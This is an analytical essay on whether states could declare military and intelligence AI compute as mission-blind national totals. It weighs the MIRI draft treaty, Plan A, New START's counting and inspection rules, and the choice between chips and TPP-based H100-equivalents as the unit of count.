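# Declaring national-security AI compute as totals only: what aggregate, mission-blind reports can limit and how they could be checked

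## What a totals-only declaration is, and why a state might offer one

A totals-only declaration is a report in which a state gives only the combined size of its military and intelligence AI computing, without listing sites or saying what the computers do. The idea comes from arms control, where rivals have long exchanged figures about forces they would rather keep hidden. It is meant to address an early difficulty in setting any international limit on advanced AI, which arises because the computers a government guards most closely are among those its rivals most want to know about.

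Proposals for such limits tend to start from hardware, because it is the part of AI development that outsiders might be able to count. Developers train the most capable models on thousands of accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors specialized for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. These chips are expensive, and few companies can make them. A cluster is a set of accelerators that stand together or share work over a network, and it can be as small as a cabinet or as large as a campus.

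A bare count of chips can mislead because accelerators differ so much in speed. The usual remedy is to convert every chip into H100-equivalents, multiples of Nvidia's H100 accelerator. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the unit at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. It also expresses the unit as speed multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits (989 × 16 = 15,824), so that chips working at other precisions fit on the same scale. A state that owns a thousand chips, each two and a half times as fast as an H100, declares 2,500 H100-equivalents.

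### Aggregate and mission-blind

A declaration is aggregate if it gives a total for many sites without listing them. It is mission-blind if it reveals nothing about what the computers are used for. A declaration can have either property without the other.

Take an invented state with five defense clusters. Its own ministry knows the following:

| Cluster | Region | Chips | H100-equivalents | Use |
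|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals station | North | 8,000, rated 2.5 each | 20,000 | Translating and sorting intercepts |
| Naval laboratory | North | 6,000, rated 1 each | 6,000 | Submarine acoustics |
| Supply depot | Center | 2,000, rated 1 each | 2,000 | Maintenance schedules |
| Weapons laboratory | Center | 12,000, rated 1 each | 12,000 | Warhead simulation |
| Cyber command | South | 4,000, rated 2.5 each | 10,000 | Training models to find software flaws |

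If the state hands over the whole table with an address for each row, it has filed a site register that is neither aggregate nor mission-blind. If it deletes the last column and replaces the revealing names with numbers, the declaration becomes mission-blind. It is still a site register, not an aggregate, because a rival receives five addresses and the size of the cluster at each. The rival would have to work out for itself that warhead designers use the machine at the fourth address, but that may not take long.

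Regional totals for the same state would be 26,000 H100-equivalents in the north, 14,000 in the center and 10,000 in the south. A national total would be 50,000 H100-equivalents, or 32,000 chips if the parties had agreed to count chips and ignore their speed. Both reports are aggregate and mission-blind, and both are totals-only declarations in the sense used here. The regional report would still reveal the exact size of the southern site, because the south has only one cluster.

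The state could also break its total down by purpose, with 30,000 for intelligence and cyber operations, 18,000 for weapons and naval research, and 2,000 for logistics. That report would be aggregate but not mission-blind, because a rival would learn the state's priorities from it, though not any addresses.

Neither property determines who may read the report. A state can publish a national total, or give a site register to one rival confidentially. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for the confidential register. The 1991 START I treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union came with a classified agreement on exchanging coordinates and site diagrams for strategic arms. The objection that sites cannot be published is therefore weaker than it appears, and a defense ministry has to argue that the rival itself should not have the list.

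### The site register in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues are on the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every cognitive task. Their November 2025 paper includes a full draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts AI training and research. Article V of the draft sets out a detailed site register, which shows how much a totals-only declaration leaves out.

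The article applies to every "covered chip cluster", which is any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount 16 H100s carry. Chips belong to one cluster if they stand in the same place, if the links between their host machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on tasks together over a network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The threshold is low enough that three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building cross it, and Scher and colleagues note that every supercomputer does. They chose the number partly because a training run of the size their treaty forbids would take about two years on 16 H100s.

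Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each state must find all such clusters on its territory, move them into declared facilities where necessary, and send a register to the treaty's technical body. The register gives the location, type and quantity of the chips in each cluster, their serial numbers or other unique identifiers where these exist, and the interconnects that link them. The state must update it at least every 90 days. Between updates, the state must announce any planned transfer of chips at least 14 days ahead, wait for the technical body's approval, and let inspectors watch. A broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction. The declared facilities must also be open to physical inspection, and the draft suggests as one standard that a verification team could reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with international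 flights.

The Article V register has no entry for use, so taken alone it is a real example of a report that is site-level and mission-blind, like the invented state's second report. But a specialist who reads the interconnect entry can form a fair guess about what a cluster is for, because training a model, on 2025 methods, requires far faster links between chips than inference (running a model that already exists), as Scher and colleagues themselves observe. Article VII removes that mission-blindness by subjecting declared clusters to continuous on-site verification of chip use. The methods it lists include operators' declarations of their workloads, and the technical body may arrange to rerun those workloads to check that the declarations are true.

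Article V makes no exception for armed forces or intelligence agencies, but the fifth paragraph of Article VII requires the technical body to adapt its methods to a facility's sensitivity for national security. A sensitive site might have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors, and stricter security around visits. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that militaries and intelligence agencies "may not want any monitoring of their data centers", some of which may exceed the threshold while doing work unrelated to AI. They still think it necessary to verify that these data centers do no dangerous AI work. They also worry that separate rules for sensitive sites could damage the agreement if other parties thought those rules unfair.

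This concession softens the inspection, but it comes too late for a ministry mainly concerned with keeping the site's location secret, because the site is already on the register and the other side's government takes part in monitoring it. One reason the draft gives for gathering chips into known facilities is that "consolidated assets are easier to surveil and disable if necessary", which should deter a state from breakout, a sudden dash to the prohibited capability before others can respond. That reasoning seems sound for the treaty as a whole, but a general would see the known facilities as a list of targets.

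### What Plan A asks states to declare

The other detailed proposal is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, released in July 2026. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), describes an agreement in 2029, a pause in frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and a restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count the chips and audit the data centers, and developers train models only in audited clusters.

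Under the chip rules described in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, factories, buyers and data centers would register with their government and submit to inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. A data center that trains AI would enter basic facts about its work, such as the size of its training runs, in a public database, and there would have to be a way to prove that it runs the code it claims to run. Eventually, cryptographic software on the chips would let either the United States or China stop them at any time, with cruder off-switches as a stopgap if that technology is late.

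Plan A is nearly the reverse of a totals-only declaration on the two properties defined above, because it works at the level of the individual data center and covers what training sites are used for. Neither Alexander's list nor Gan's summary mentions military or intelligence clusters. A defense ministry would find the rules hard to accept as they stand, since they would let a rival switch off machines that process wartime intelligence.

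The plan's coverage target suggests that a broad exemption would not fit either. A news summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), reports that the plan tracks 98.5 percent of chips through audited facilities called "whitesites". A critic, Friedman, gives the figure as approximately 99 percent of global AI compute in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. The looser figure would leave 150,000 of every ten million H100-equivalents untracked, and that remainder has to cover smuggled chips, lost chips and honest errors before it can cover any government's secret clusters. Scher and colleagues think a single data center above 100,000 H100-equivalents is already hard to hide. If defense clusters grow to more than a percent or two of the world's stock, a plan with this target has to bring them under some form of declaration or give up the target.

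Friedman also doubts that Plan A's verification is as independent of trust as its supporters claim. The parties would still have to trust each other's baseline declarations, the rules for classifying what they find, and the other side's willingness not to use inspections for spying. He adds that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems do not exist yet, and core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has either not started or is behind schedule. A totals-only declaration somewhat reduces the spying problem, since foreign inspectors have fewer reasons to enter. But it makes the baseline harder to verify, because a single number, unlike a list of sites, doesn't tell inspectors where to check.

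### Why offer a total at all

Despite that weakness, the case for a total depends on what a state would do otherwise. For defense clusters, the likely alternative is no declaration at all.

Staying silent about defense compute also has disadvantages for the state itself. Scher and colleagues argue that, under schemes in which owners submit chips voluntarily, China and the United States will each assume the other is hiding chips. An undeclared defense sector invites the same suspicion, which gives each side a reason to build against its worst estimate of the other. Even a declared figure that the rival doesn't believe gives its analysts something to compare with their own estimate. It also puts the declaring government on record, so that a secret cluster discovered later becomes evidence of a false statement.

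The drawback may also be smaller than it sounds. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate data centers down to around 10,000 H100-equivalents, while the prospects at 1,000 are unclear and those below 100 look poor. If they are right, a capable rival would probably already know about three of the invented state's five clusters. A site register would add the small sites, the exact contents, and official confirmation, which a ministry can still hope to protect and a total would mostly withhold.

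Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to assure a rival of compliance can threaten a state's security. In Gan's own model, two countries can sustain a pause only as long as the monitoring that deters cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. With his illustrative numbers, voluntary cooperation lasts until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules it out from the start. The model counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not the harm that openness does to security. For a weapons laboratory or a signals station, that harm could well outweigh the resources spent, and including it would also make cooperation harder to sustain.

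A totals-only declaration is an attempt to reduce this burden. Whether it helps on balance is less clear, because it also provides less assurance, and in Gan's model a state that learns less about its rival has a weaker deterrent against cheating. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on how well states can tell whether others comply. So a design that is easier for a defense ministry to sign may be harder for the other side's legislature to accept. How much that matters depends on what the total is for, since a figure that two governments exchange to calm each other's estimates needs less checking than one that has to stay under an agreed ceiling.

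### Where the talks stand

Governments are not yet choosing between these designs. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on September 25, 2026 a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's statement a day later called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". There is no public sign that this dialogue or the November 2026 meeting in Shenzhen includes declarations of compute, for defense or any other use.

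No published agreement text appears to rest on totals alone, so anyone who wants to judge the idea has to assemble it from parts designed for other purposes. The MIRI draft supplies a counting unit, a threshold for what counts as a cluster, and the principle that sensitive sites may get lighter inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to verify where chips are. In the first, inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras so that declared chips do not leave, which requires a list of sites. The second is remote location attestation, in which a mechanism on the chip lets outsiders confirm its position from a distance. This might suit a regional design if it could place a chip within a region without giving its address.

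The remaining part, a limit on a national total, comes from nuclear arms control. The usual model is New START, the US-Russian treaty that capped deployed strategic weapons until it expired in February 2026. A national limit is the only one of these parts that two hostile states have ratified and operated under for years.

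## What New START counted, exchanged and published

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, and the treaty took effect on February 5, 2011. It covered strategic nuclear weapons, the long-range ones with which the United States and Russia can strike each other's territory. Article II, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints with the rest of the treaty, sets three ceilings for each side:

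- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers
- 700 deployed intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs, fired from land), submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not

The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), a guide for members of the US Congress, gives the same figures. Both countries had seven years to meet these limits, and both announced that they had done so by February 2018. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026) explains the ceiling of 800, which applied in addition to the 700, as a guard against breakout. A state with hundreds of spare launchers could fill them from its stored missiles, which the treaty did not cap.

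New START's limits were aggregate, and Article II let each side choose its own mix of forces within them. The 1991 START I treaty was stricter. It separately capped warheads on mobile ICBMs at 1,100, for example, because American planners thought some Soviet weapons were more dangerous than others. By 2010 they worried less about those differences and wanted more freedom over their own forces. A defense ministry that wants to be held to a single national total, without disclosing the breakdown, can therefore fairly cite Article II as a precedent.

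### What counted as one warhead

A side could deliver more nuclear weapons than it counted toward the ceiling of 1,550. For missiles, Article III counts the re-entry vehicles actually on board, each a cone that carries one warhead through the atmosphere. A heavy bomber counts as one warhead, although it can carry 16 to 20 weapons. Sixty bombers would therefore add 60 to the declared total but could carry up to 1,200 weapons.

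The negotiators adopted this rule because neither country keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so an inspector would find the bombers empty. They still needed some number for each bomber, and the Congressional Research Service calls their choice arbitrary. The treaty neither limited nor tracked stored warheads, including those taken off missiles.

START I had used a method closer to how most proposals would measure computing power. The parties counted launchers, which satellites can see, and multiplied them by an agreed number of warheads for each missile type, usually the largest number the type had carried in tests. A total in H100-equivalents works similarly, because an idle chip counts as much as a busy one. Counting this way tends to overstate what is in use, but inspectors don't have to measure the actual load, which under New START meant opening up missiles.

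The treaty also fixed when new missiles and launchers began to count. A missile counted when it first left the factory, a silo when workers first installed and closed its door, and a submarine's launch tubes when the submarine first entered the water. If one side thought a new kind of weapon was emerging, it could take the question to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, a standing committee of the two governments. A rule for chips would need similar counting rules and a similar committee, and would probably need the committee far more often.

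### What the public saw and what the governments exchanged

People who cite New START as a precedent for declaring totals are usually thinking of its published numbers. Article VII allowed but did not require either government to publish the totals that counted toward the three limits. The two governments gave each other far more information than those totals.

| Information | What the other government received | What could become public |
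|---|---|---|
| National totals under the three limits | An update every six months | Either government could publish them |
| Warheads at each missile base, as a sum | An entry in the shared database | The owner could publish its own data; the other side needed agreement |
| Warheads on each missile at a base | A briefing when inspectors arrived | Same rule |
| Serial number of each missile and bomber | An entry in the shared database | Nothing, unless both agreed |
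| Coordinates and site diagrams | Precise locations for declared facilities | Nothing, unless both agreed |
| Movements between facilities | A notification and a database update | The owner could publish its own data; the other side needed agreement |

The United States and Russia exchanged much more data than they published. In May 2023, after Russia had stopped sending data, the US State Department published the American totals but withheld the rest of the US data. Its fact sheet described the published figures as "a small portion" of what Russia would normally have received that March.

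Much of the verification depended on knowing where missiles and launchers were supposed to be. The treaty confined deployed ICBM launchers to ICBM bases and stored missiles to a list of facility types, and a missile in transit between facilities had to arrive within 30 days. Russia had to give notice 48 hours before a new solid-fuel missile left the plant at Votkinsk, and again when it reached its destination. An American analyst who spotted a missile at an unlisted site would therefore have found a violation without recounting Russia's missiles. The parties also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other national technical means, or to hide weapons from them, though some customary cover at ICBM bases was allowed. If a state declares only a total of its AI compute, a rival that finds a cluster anywhere in the country can't tell whether the total already includes it.

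### Eighteen inspections a year

The treaty also allowed up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten, called Type One, were for bases that housed missiles, submarines and bombers. The other eight, called Type Two, were for places such as storage depots, repair shops and test ranges. Type Two inspections also covered formerly declared sites, to confirm that nobody had put them back to use. Inspectors could read the serial numbers on the missiles and compare them with the database.

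The check on warheads is the part most relevant to a totals-only design, because it went in steps from a total to a single missile. The database gave the number of warheads on all the missiles at a base. When the inspectors arrived, their hosts told them how many were on each missile. The inspectors then picked one missile to check instead of counting every warhead. The hosts opened its front end and put covers over the re-entry vehicles that hid their design but not their number.

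Suppose a state loads extra warheads onto one missile in ten, and the other side spends all ten of its Type One inspections for the year on randomly chosen missiles. The chance that every inspection misses the violation is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, so the state has roughly a two-in-three chance of being caught within the year. If it cheats on only one missile in fifty, it escapes detection about 82 percent of the time but gains very little. Random sampling therefore deters violations large enough to matter, provided the inspectors choose from a complete list. Some proposals would adapt this method to compute, and they also need a complete list.

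New START limited and published totals, but its verification went down to individual missiles. If a government offers to declare a total for its defense compute on the New START model, and means only the published numbers, it is offering a small part of what the treaty required.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure in the systems that combined data exchange with inspections, including New START, although they faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations. Some weaker predecessors missed major violations. Baker also notes that Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and he infers that secrecy about the location of data centers is a manageable problem. That inference counts against declaring only totals, because disclosing the location of a signals-intelligence cluster seems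 a smaller thing to ask of rivals than disclosing the locations of missile bases.

There are two reasons to be careful with New START as a precedent. First, declaring silos and bomber bases revealed little because satellites could already see them, whereas a cluster of a few hundred chips in an ordinary building may be secret. Second, on February 6, 2026, Russia's delegate to the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, complained of Ukrainian strikes on strategic facilities that Russia had declared under New START, and alleged that Western intelligence had helped. The treaty data may have played no part, since satellites can find such bases without it. The complaint could still make military officials reluctant to sign a register of computing sites.

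### Two precedents that did rest on totals

The Moscow Treaty, which George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed in May 2002, was much closer to a totals-only agreement. It limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads, but it had no verification provisions of its own and did not define a deployed warhead. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States counted bomber weapons stored near the bombers at their bases, while Russia counted no bomber weapons. The treaty allowed both methods, even though they measured different things.

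The reporting duty was just as limited. Each side had to give its number only once, on December 31, 2012, the date the limit applied. New START replaced the Moscow Treaty in February 2011, so the earlier treaty ended without any test of whether either side had complied.

The Moscow Treaty didn't cause much trouble, but for most of its life each government could also check the other's forces through START I's inspections and six-monthly data on launchers. After START I expired in December 2009, the Moscow Treaty stood alone for only fourteen months, and the two governments spent much of that time negotiating or ratifying New START. This is weak evidence that a bare total can work between rivals, and somewhat better evidence that one can work as an addition to a stronger agreement.

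The other precedent concerns plutonium, which can fuel both reactors and bombs. In 1997 nine states (Belgium, Britain, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland and the United States) agreed on guidelines for managing their civil plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, circulated them the next year as INFCIRC/549. Each state agreed to publish each year how much separated civil plutonium it holds, in a few broad categories, and an estimate of the plutonium in its spent reactor fuel. The figures are national totals and do not list sites. The guidelines are not a treaty and give the IAEA no new right to check the numbers. However, its inspectors already verify the same material under separate agreements in the participating states without nuclear weapons, such as Japan and Germany.

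Most of the nine kept reporting voluntarily for more than two decades. China stopped after its figure for the end of 2016, when it was building fast reactors and larger reprocessing plants. It had declared only about 40 kilograms, but those plants could make the total matter. No rule required China to explain itself, and it faced no penalty. One case proves little, but it suggests that a state may keep reporting a voluntary total while the number is of little interest and stop once rivals would want to see it.

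INFCIRC/549 also differs in that it covers the civil stock and leaves out the plutonium in weapons, whereas a defense total would cover only the military side of a technology that is mostly civil. So in neither precedent did rivals report bare totals, year after year, for forces they regard as secret, with nothing else to check those totals against. New START came closest in its last three years.

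### Which premises hold for chips

The appeal to New START rests on several premises about missiles, and chips satisfy some of them much better than others.

**The items can be counted.** Missiles, submarines and bombers are large and number in the hundreds, and most of their launchers are visible to satellites. An inspector inside a data center can count accelerators too. An analyst outside sees only the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines, and mostly has to guess at the contents. This is a problem for totals-only declarations, which aim to avoid giving access.

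New START counted warheads without regard to their explosive power, which varies greatly. This convention worked because both sides accepted it and because there were few types of weapon and they changed slowly. Article III lists every existing type of missile and bomber in a few lines. Chips can also be counted by a convention, the H100-equivalent, so on this point the comparison is better than critics might think. But manufacturers bring out faster chips every year or two, with different strengths in memory and networking, so the conversion table would need regular revision, and each revision would change at least one party's total.

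New START, signed in 2010, relied heavily on the premise that new missiles take a long time to build. The Congressional Research Service explains that Washington relaxed some of START I's controls on mobile missiles partly because Russia was adding fewer than ten missiles a year, compared with dozens a year in the 1980s. One American inspector at Votkinsk recalled that months could go by without a missile to inspect. At that rate, little can change between six-monthly reports, so they are frequent enough. The world's stock of AI chips grows far faster, so a ceiling or reporting interval that suits one year may be useless a few years later.

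But slow construction did less to protect the warhead limit, because both countries keep warheads in storage that they could load onto missiles already deployed. Civilian chips are a similar reserve for compute, since a government that can requisition a commercial data center has capacity that no defense total will show.

**The items New START limited have no civilian use.** The negotiators therefore had few owners to consider and no commercial market to protect. The comparison with chips fails here, because the same accelerator can train a chatbot or sort intercepts, and can switch between the two in an afternoon. Baker treats AI chips as more like nuclear material, which has both civil and military uses and for which the IAEA checks national inventories. That makes plutonium a better analogue than missiles. But IAEA inspections in states without nuclear weapons depend on each state declaring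 where its nuclear material is, so this analogue counts against declaring only totals.

The premise that counting can ignore the mission holds up best. New START did not require either side to reveal what a missile was aimed at, and it counted a conventional warhead on an ICBM the same as a nuclear one. A chip total can likewise include a cluster without showing whether it simulates warheads or schedules maintenance.

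Even so, New START was not completely blind to missions. A heavy bomber counted only if it was equipped for nuclear weapons. The United States removed its B-1 bombers from the total by showing Russian inspectors that they could no longer carry such weapons, and a side that split one type of bomber between nuclear and conventional roles generally had to keep the two groups at separate bases. Counting bombers therefore required knowing roughly what they were for. A total for defense compute would require the same knowledge on a larger scale, since someone must determine that a cluster is a defense cluster before adding it. Inspectors could check a bomber's role by looking at its bomb bays and pylons, but the evidence of a cluster's role may be in a contract or on an organization chart.

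### Three years of New START as totals only

Russia dismantled the treaty's verification in stages, starting with inspections, but left the numerical limits in place. It had sent no notice of an inspection trip to the United States since February 2020, shortly before the pandemic, and in August 2022 it declared its own facilities temporarily exempt from inspection. It cited COVID-19 and Western flight and visa restrictions, which it argued kept its inspectors at home while Americans could travel freely. The United States replied that it had been ready to receive Russian inspectors since that June.

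On February 21, 2023, Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. He mentioned the war in Ukraine, Western hopes for Russia's "strategic defeat", and the arsenals of Britain and France, which US-Russian totals do not include. The treaty has a withdrawal clause but none for suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid. Russia skipped the data update due in March, and the United States withheld its own in response. On June 1, the United States also stopped sending notifications and missile flight-test data and revoked Russian inspectors' visas.

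Both governments still promised to respect the three central limits. From 2023 to 2026 New START was in effect an agreement on totals alone, with neither country letting the other check on the ground. Neither side renounced this arrangement, but it is harder to establish whether both stayed under 1,550 warheads. Satellite images can be used to count silos but don't show how many warheads each missile carries, which inspections had been the means of finding out. The US State Department continued to express concern about Russian compliance in its annual reports to Congress.

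In September 2025 Putin offered to keep the central limits for one year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same and did nothing to upset the balance. Breaking Defense's *New START expires* reports that the proposal included no verification measures. Washington never formally accepted it. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, and Donald Trump wrote that day that it had been badly negotiated and that American experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), Russian officials said on February 11 that Russia would observe the old limits as long as the United States did.

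The numerical limits therefore lasted longer than the inspections and, in a weak, conditional form, longer than the treaty. This makes some sense, because a government can keep to a total by itself and stop when it likes. Inspections require visas, flights and a rival willing to admit inspectors, and they tend to stop when relations are worst. Durability is an advantage of a bare total, but much of it comes from how little the total requires of anyone.

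### Keep the inspections or keep the numbers

American specialists have since argued about whether New START's numerical limits or its inspections were worth more. Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t*, favors inspections. He helped negotiate New START and is deputy director of a security research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. He proposes a legally binding treaty with Russia built from data exchanges, notifications, inspections and regular meetings. Numerical limits would be "either wholly unnecessary" or safely higher than the old ones. The data would cover each side's whole nuclear arsenal, including the stored warheads that New START did not count, and inspectors would visit the storage sites to confirm it.

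The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, and Washington wants to be free to respond. He therefore thinks a ceiling shared with Russia would be the hardest thing to negotiate and the first thing critics would attack. In his view, the United States and Russia still need to avoid expensive mistakes about each other, and openness helps them do that even if both arsenals grow.

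Those who argue for keeping the limits fear a rapid buildup. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, told a Senate committee in February 2026 that the United States should accept Putin's offer of an extra year under the limits, because Russia could load stored warheads onto its missiles very quickly and would pull ahead. Johnson's *Sealing Pandora's Box*, a law journal note written before the treaty expired, goes further. Johnson argues that the United States should observe the limits unilaterally, keep publishing its totals and giving notice of missile launches, and not interfere with Russian satellites. It should do so even if Russia exceeds the limits, unless Russia gains a significant military advantage. He expects this to avoid the cost of an arms race and leave some good will for later agreements.

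Opponents of a ceiling reply that it restrains the United States more than its rivals. Charles Richard, a former head of US Strategic Command, told the same committee that another year would not constrain Russia as it constrained the United States, and would keep Washington from responding to China. Heather Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted that during the treaty's life American nuclear systems had fallen by 17 percent while Russia's had risen by 22 percent and China's by 29 percent. Russia's increase could have happened within the limits, because a party below its ceiling may build up to it and the treaty didn't cover shorter-range weapons. Nuclear forces outside a total can therefore grow substantially even while every party observes it.

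The two camps disagree mainly about which danger is greater. If each side is likely to overestimate the other and build up in response, data and access help and a ceiling adds little. If a side might move quickly from a stock it already holds, a ceiling gives both a reason to hold back, though Gottemoeller's version depends on a restraint that nobody could have inspected. Both dangers seem real for compute. Albertson's argument is more troubling for a totals-only declaration, because he would keep the parts of New START that such a declaration leaves out. He also argues from American circumstances, and treats limits as an obstacle to avoid this decade without claiming that they were worthless in 2010.

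A middle position suits the defense-total idea better. Brookings' *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age*, a commentary published after New START expired, recommends data exchanges, statements about planned forces, and "politically endorsed aggregate benchmarks" in place of binding ceilings. Monitoring would test whether a state's behavior fits its declared plans rather than confirm exact numbers. Each state would disclose enough to calm its rivals' worst fears but withhold operational detail.

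A similar arrangement could work for defense clusters, but their declared totals would be much harder to check from outside. When the exchange of data stopped in 2023, American and Russian analysts could still count silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, which gave them a rough upper limit on the number of warheads. Analysts would need similar outside evidence to judge whether a declared chip total was plausible. The most likely sources are the buildings and their electricity supply, but these limit the possible number of chips much more loosely than silos limit the possible number of missiles.

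## What gets counted: chips, computing power, electricity, and whose clusters

Two governments that want to exchange defense totals must agree on a unit and on whose machines to count. Under any of the three candidate units (chips, H100-equivalents and megawatts), a state can expand its computing capacity in some way that its total will not show. Deciding whose machines to count is harder, because armed forces now do some of their computing on hardware that others own.

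### Counting chips

A chip count is the easiest total to understand. Chips are physical objects, many with serial numbers, and a ministry can compile the count from its purchase records. But two states that each declare 50,000 chips may own very different amounts of computing power. The table uses Nvidia's published 16-bit speeds for three of its chips.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | H100-equivalents per chip | 50,000 chips, in H100-equivalents |
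|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 0.15 | 7,500 |
| H200 | 989 | 1 | 50,000 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 2.3 | 114,000 |

The H20 is a slowed-down chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market when American export rules barred anything faster. The gap between the H200 and the B200 is closer to what the two countries might declare. According to *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the US government opened the way for H200 sales to China in January 2026, about a year after American buyers began moving to more advanced chips.

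A ceiling on chips would give both sides a reason to replace old chips with the fastest available. A state that swapped 50,000 H200s for B200s would more than double its computing power while declaring the same number of chips. The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as one chip, because the B200 consists of two pieces of silicon in one package, and the American company Cerebras makes a single processor out of an entire silicon wafer.

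### Counting computing power

A total in H100-equivalents avoids this problem by adding up speed. The measure behind it is total processing performance (TPP), which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to decide which chips need an export license. Scher and colleagues adopt its formula in their draft treaty:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that a chip performs each second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum, and neural network computation consists largely of such steps. The formula doubles MacTOPS because each step contains two operations, then multiplies the result by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 performs 494.5 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. Dividing another chip's TPP by 15,824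 gives its rating in H100-equivalents. The B200's TPP is 36,000, which gives the 2.3 in the table.

If the formula left out bit length, a state could double its total by quoting 8-bit speeds, because an H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The formula also excludes "sparse" speeds, which assume the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. Nvidia's sparse figures for the H100 are twice the ordinary ones.

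TPP is still easy to confuse with operations per second. In the MIRI draft, 15,824 is both the TPP of one H100 and the speed of sixteen H100s in trillions of operations per second, because the H100's rating uses 16-bit numbers. An official who confused the two would be wrong by a factor of sixteen.

Analysts already do this kind of conversion. CNAS estimated China's 2026 output of AI chips from two forecasts. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, expected 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, while Bloomberg expected 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of the newer 910D. CNAS converted both forecasts by TPP and averaged them to get 390,000 H200-equivalents, which under this formula are the same as H100-equivalents. The arithmetic implies a rating of about 0.76 for the 910C, which puts the two forecasts at roughly 227,000 and 553,000. No plausible dispute over the rating could produce a gap that wide, so most of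 the uncertainty is about how many chips exist. A declared total would address that directly if the other side believed it.

### What TPP leaves out

TPP measures how fast a chip calculates, not how fast it reads from memory. A chip running a language model has to hold the model in memory and reread it for each piece of text it produces, so memory often determines the speed. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80, and it reads that memory faster. The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP but 96 gigabytes. An intelligence agency running translation models over intercepts all day would get much more out of a cluster of H20s than its declared total suggests.

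Scher and colleagues consider memory important, but less so than speed. They base their unit of computing power on speed and use memory as a second test of which clusters their treaty covers. For example, 14 H20 chips are enough to exceed the treaty's memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, but it takes 107 to exceed its limit on speed.

TPP also leaves out the links between chips. Ten thousand chips have the same total whether they are in one hall, ready to train a large model together, or spread over a hundred bases and suited mainly to inference. Discounting scattered chips for this reason would be risky, because developers keep getting better at training across distant sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects that a state could use twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each for one large training run, with a penalty it would accept, such as 30 percent.

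An H100-equivalent also measures capacity only for AI. Warhead simulations usually need 64-bit numbers, and a chip's TPP is a poor guide to its speed on those. In the invented state's declaration, the weapons laboratory's 12,000 H100-equivalents would measure how much AI work the machine could do if its owners switched it to AI, which is what a rival worried about AI needs to know.

For these reasons BIS does not rely on TPP alone. A letter to the Commerce Department from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) lists the four measures BIS applies: TPP, performance density (TPP relative to the size of the silicon), interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. A licensing rule can use all four, since a chip can fail on any one of them, but a total needs a single number, and any formula that combined the four would have to weight them.

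### Who keeps the conversion table

The committee's letter also shows how one government would maintain such a table by itself. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, proposed that the United States hold China's total AI computing to 10 percent of its own. Every year the American intelligence agencies would assess which chips China could make and how many, and BIS would set its limits accordingly.

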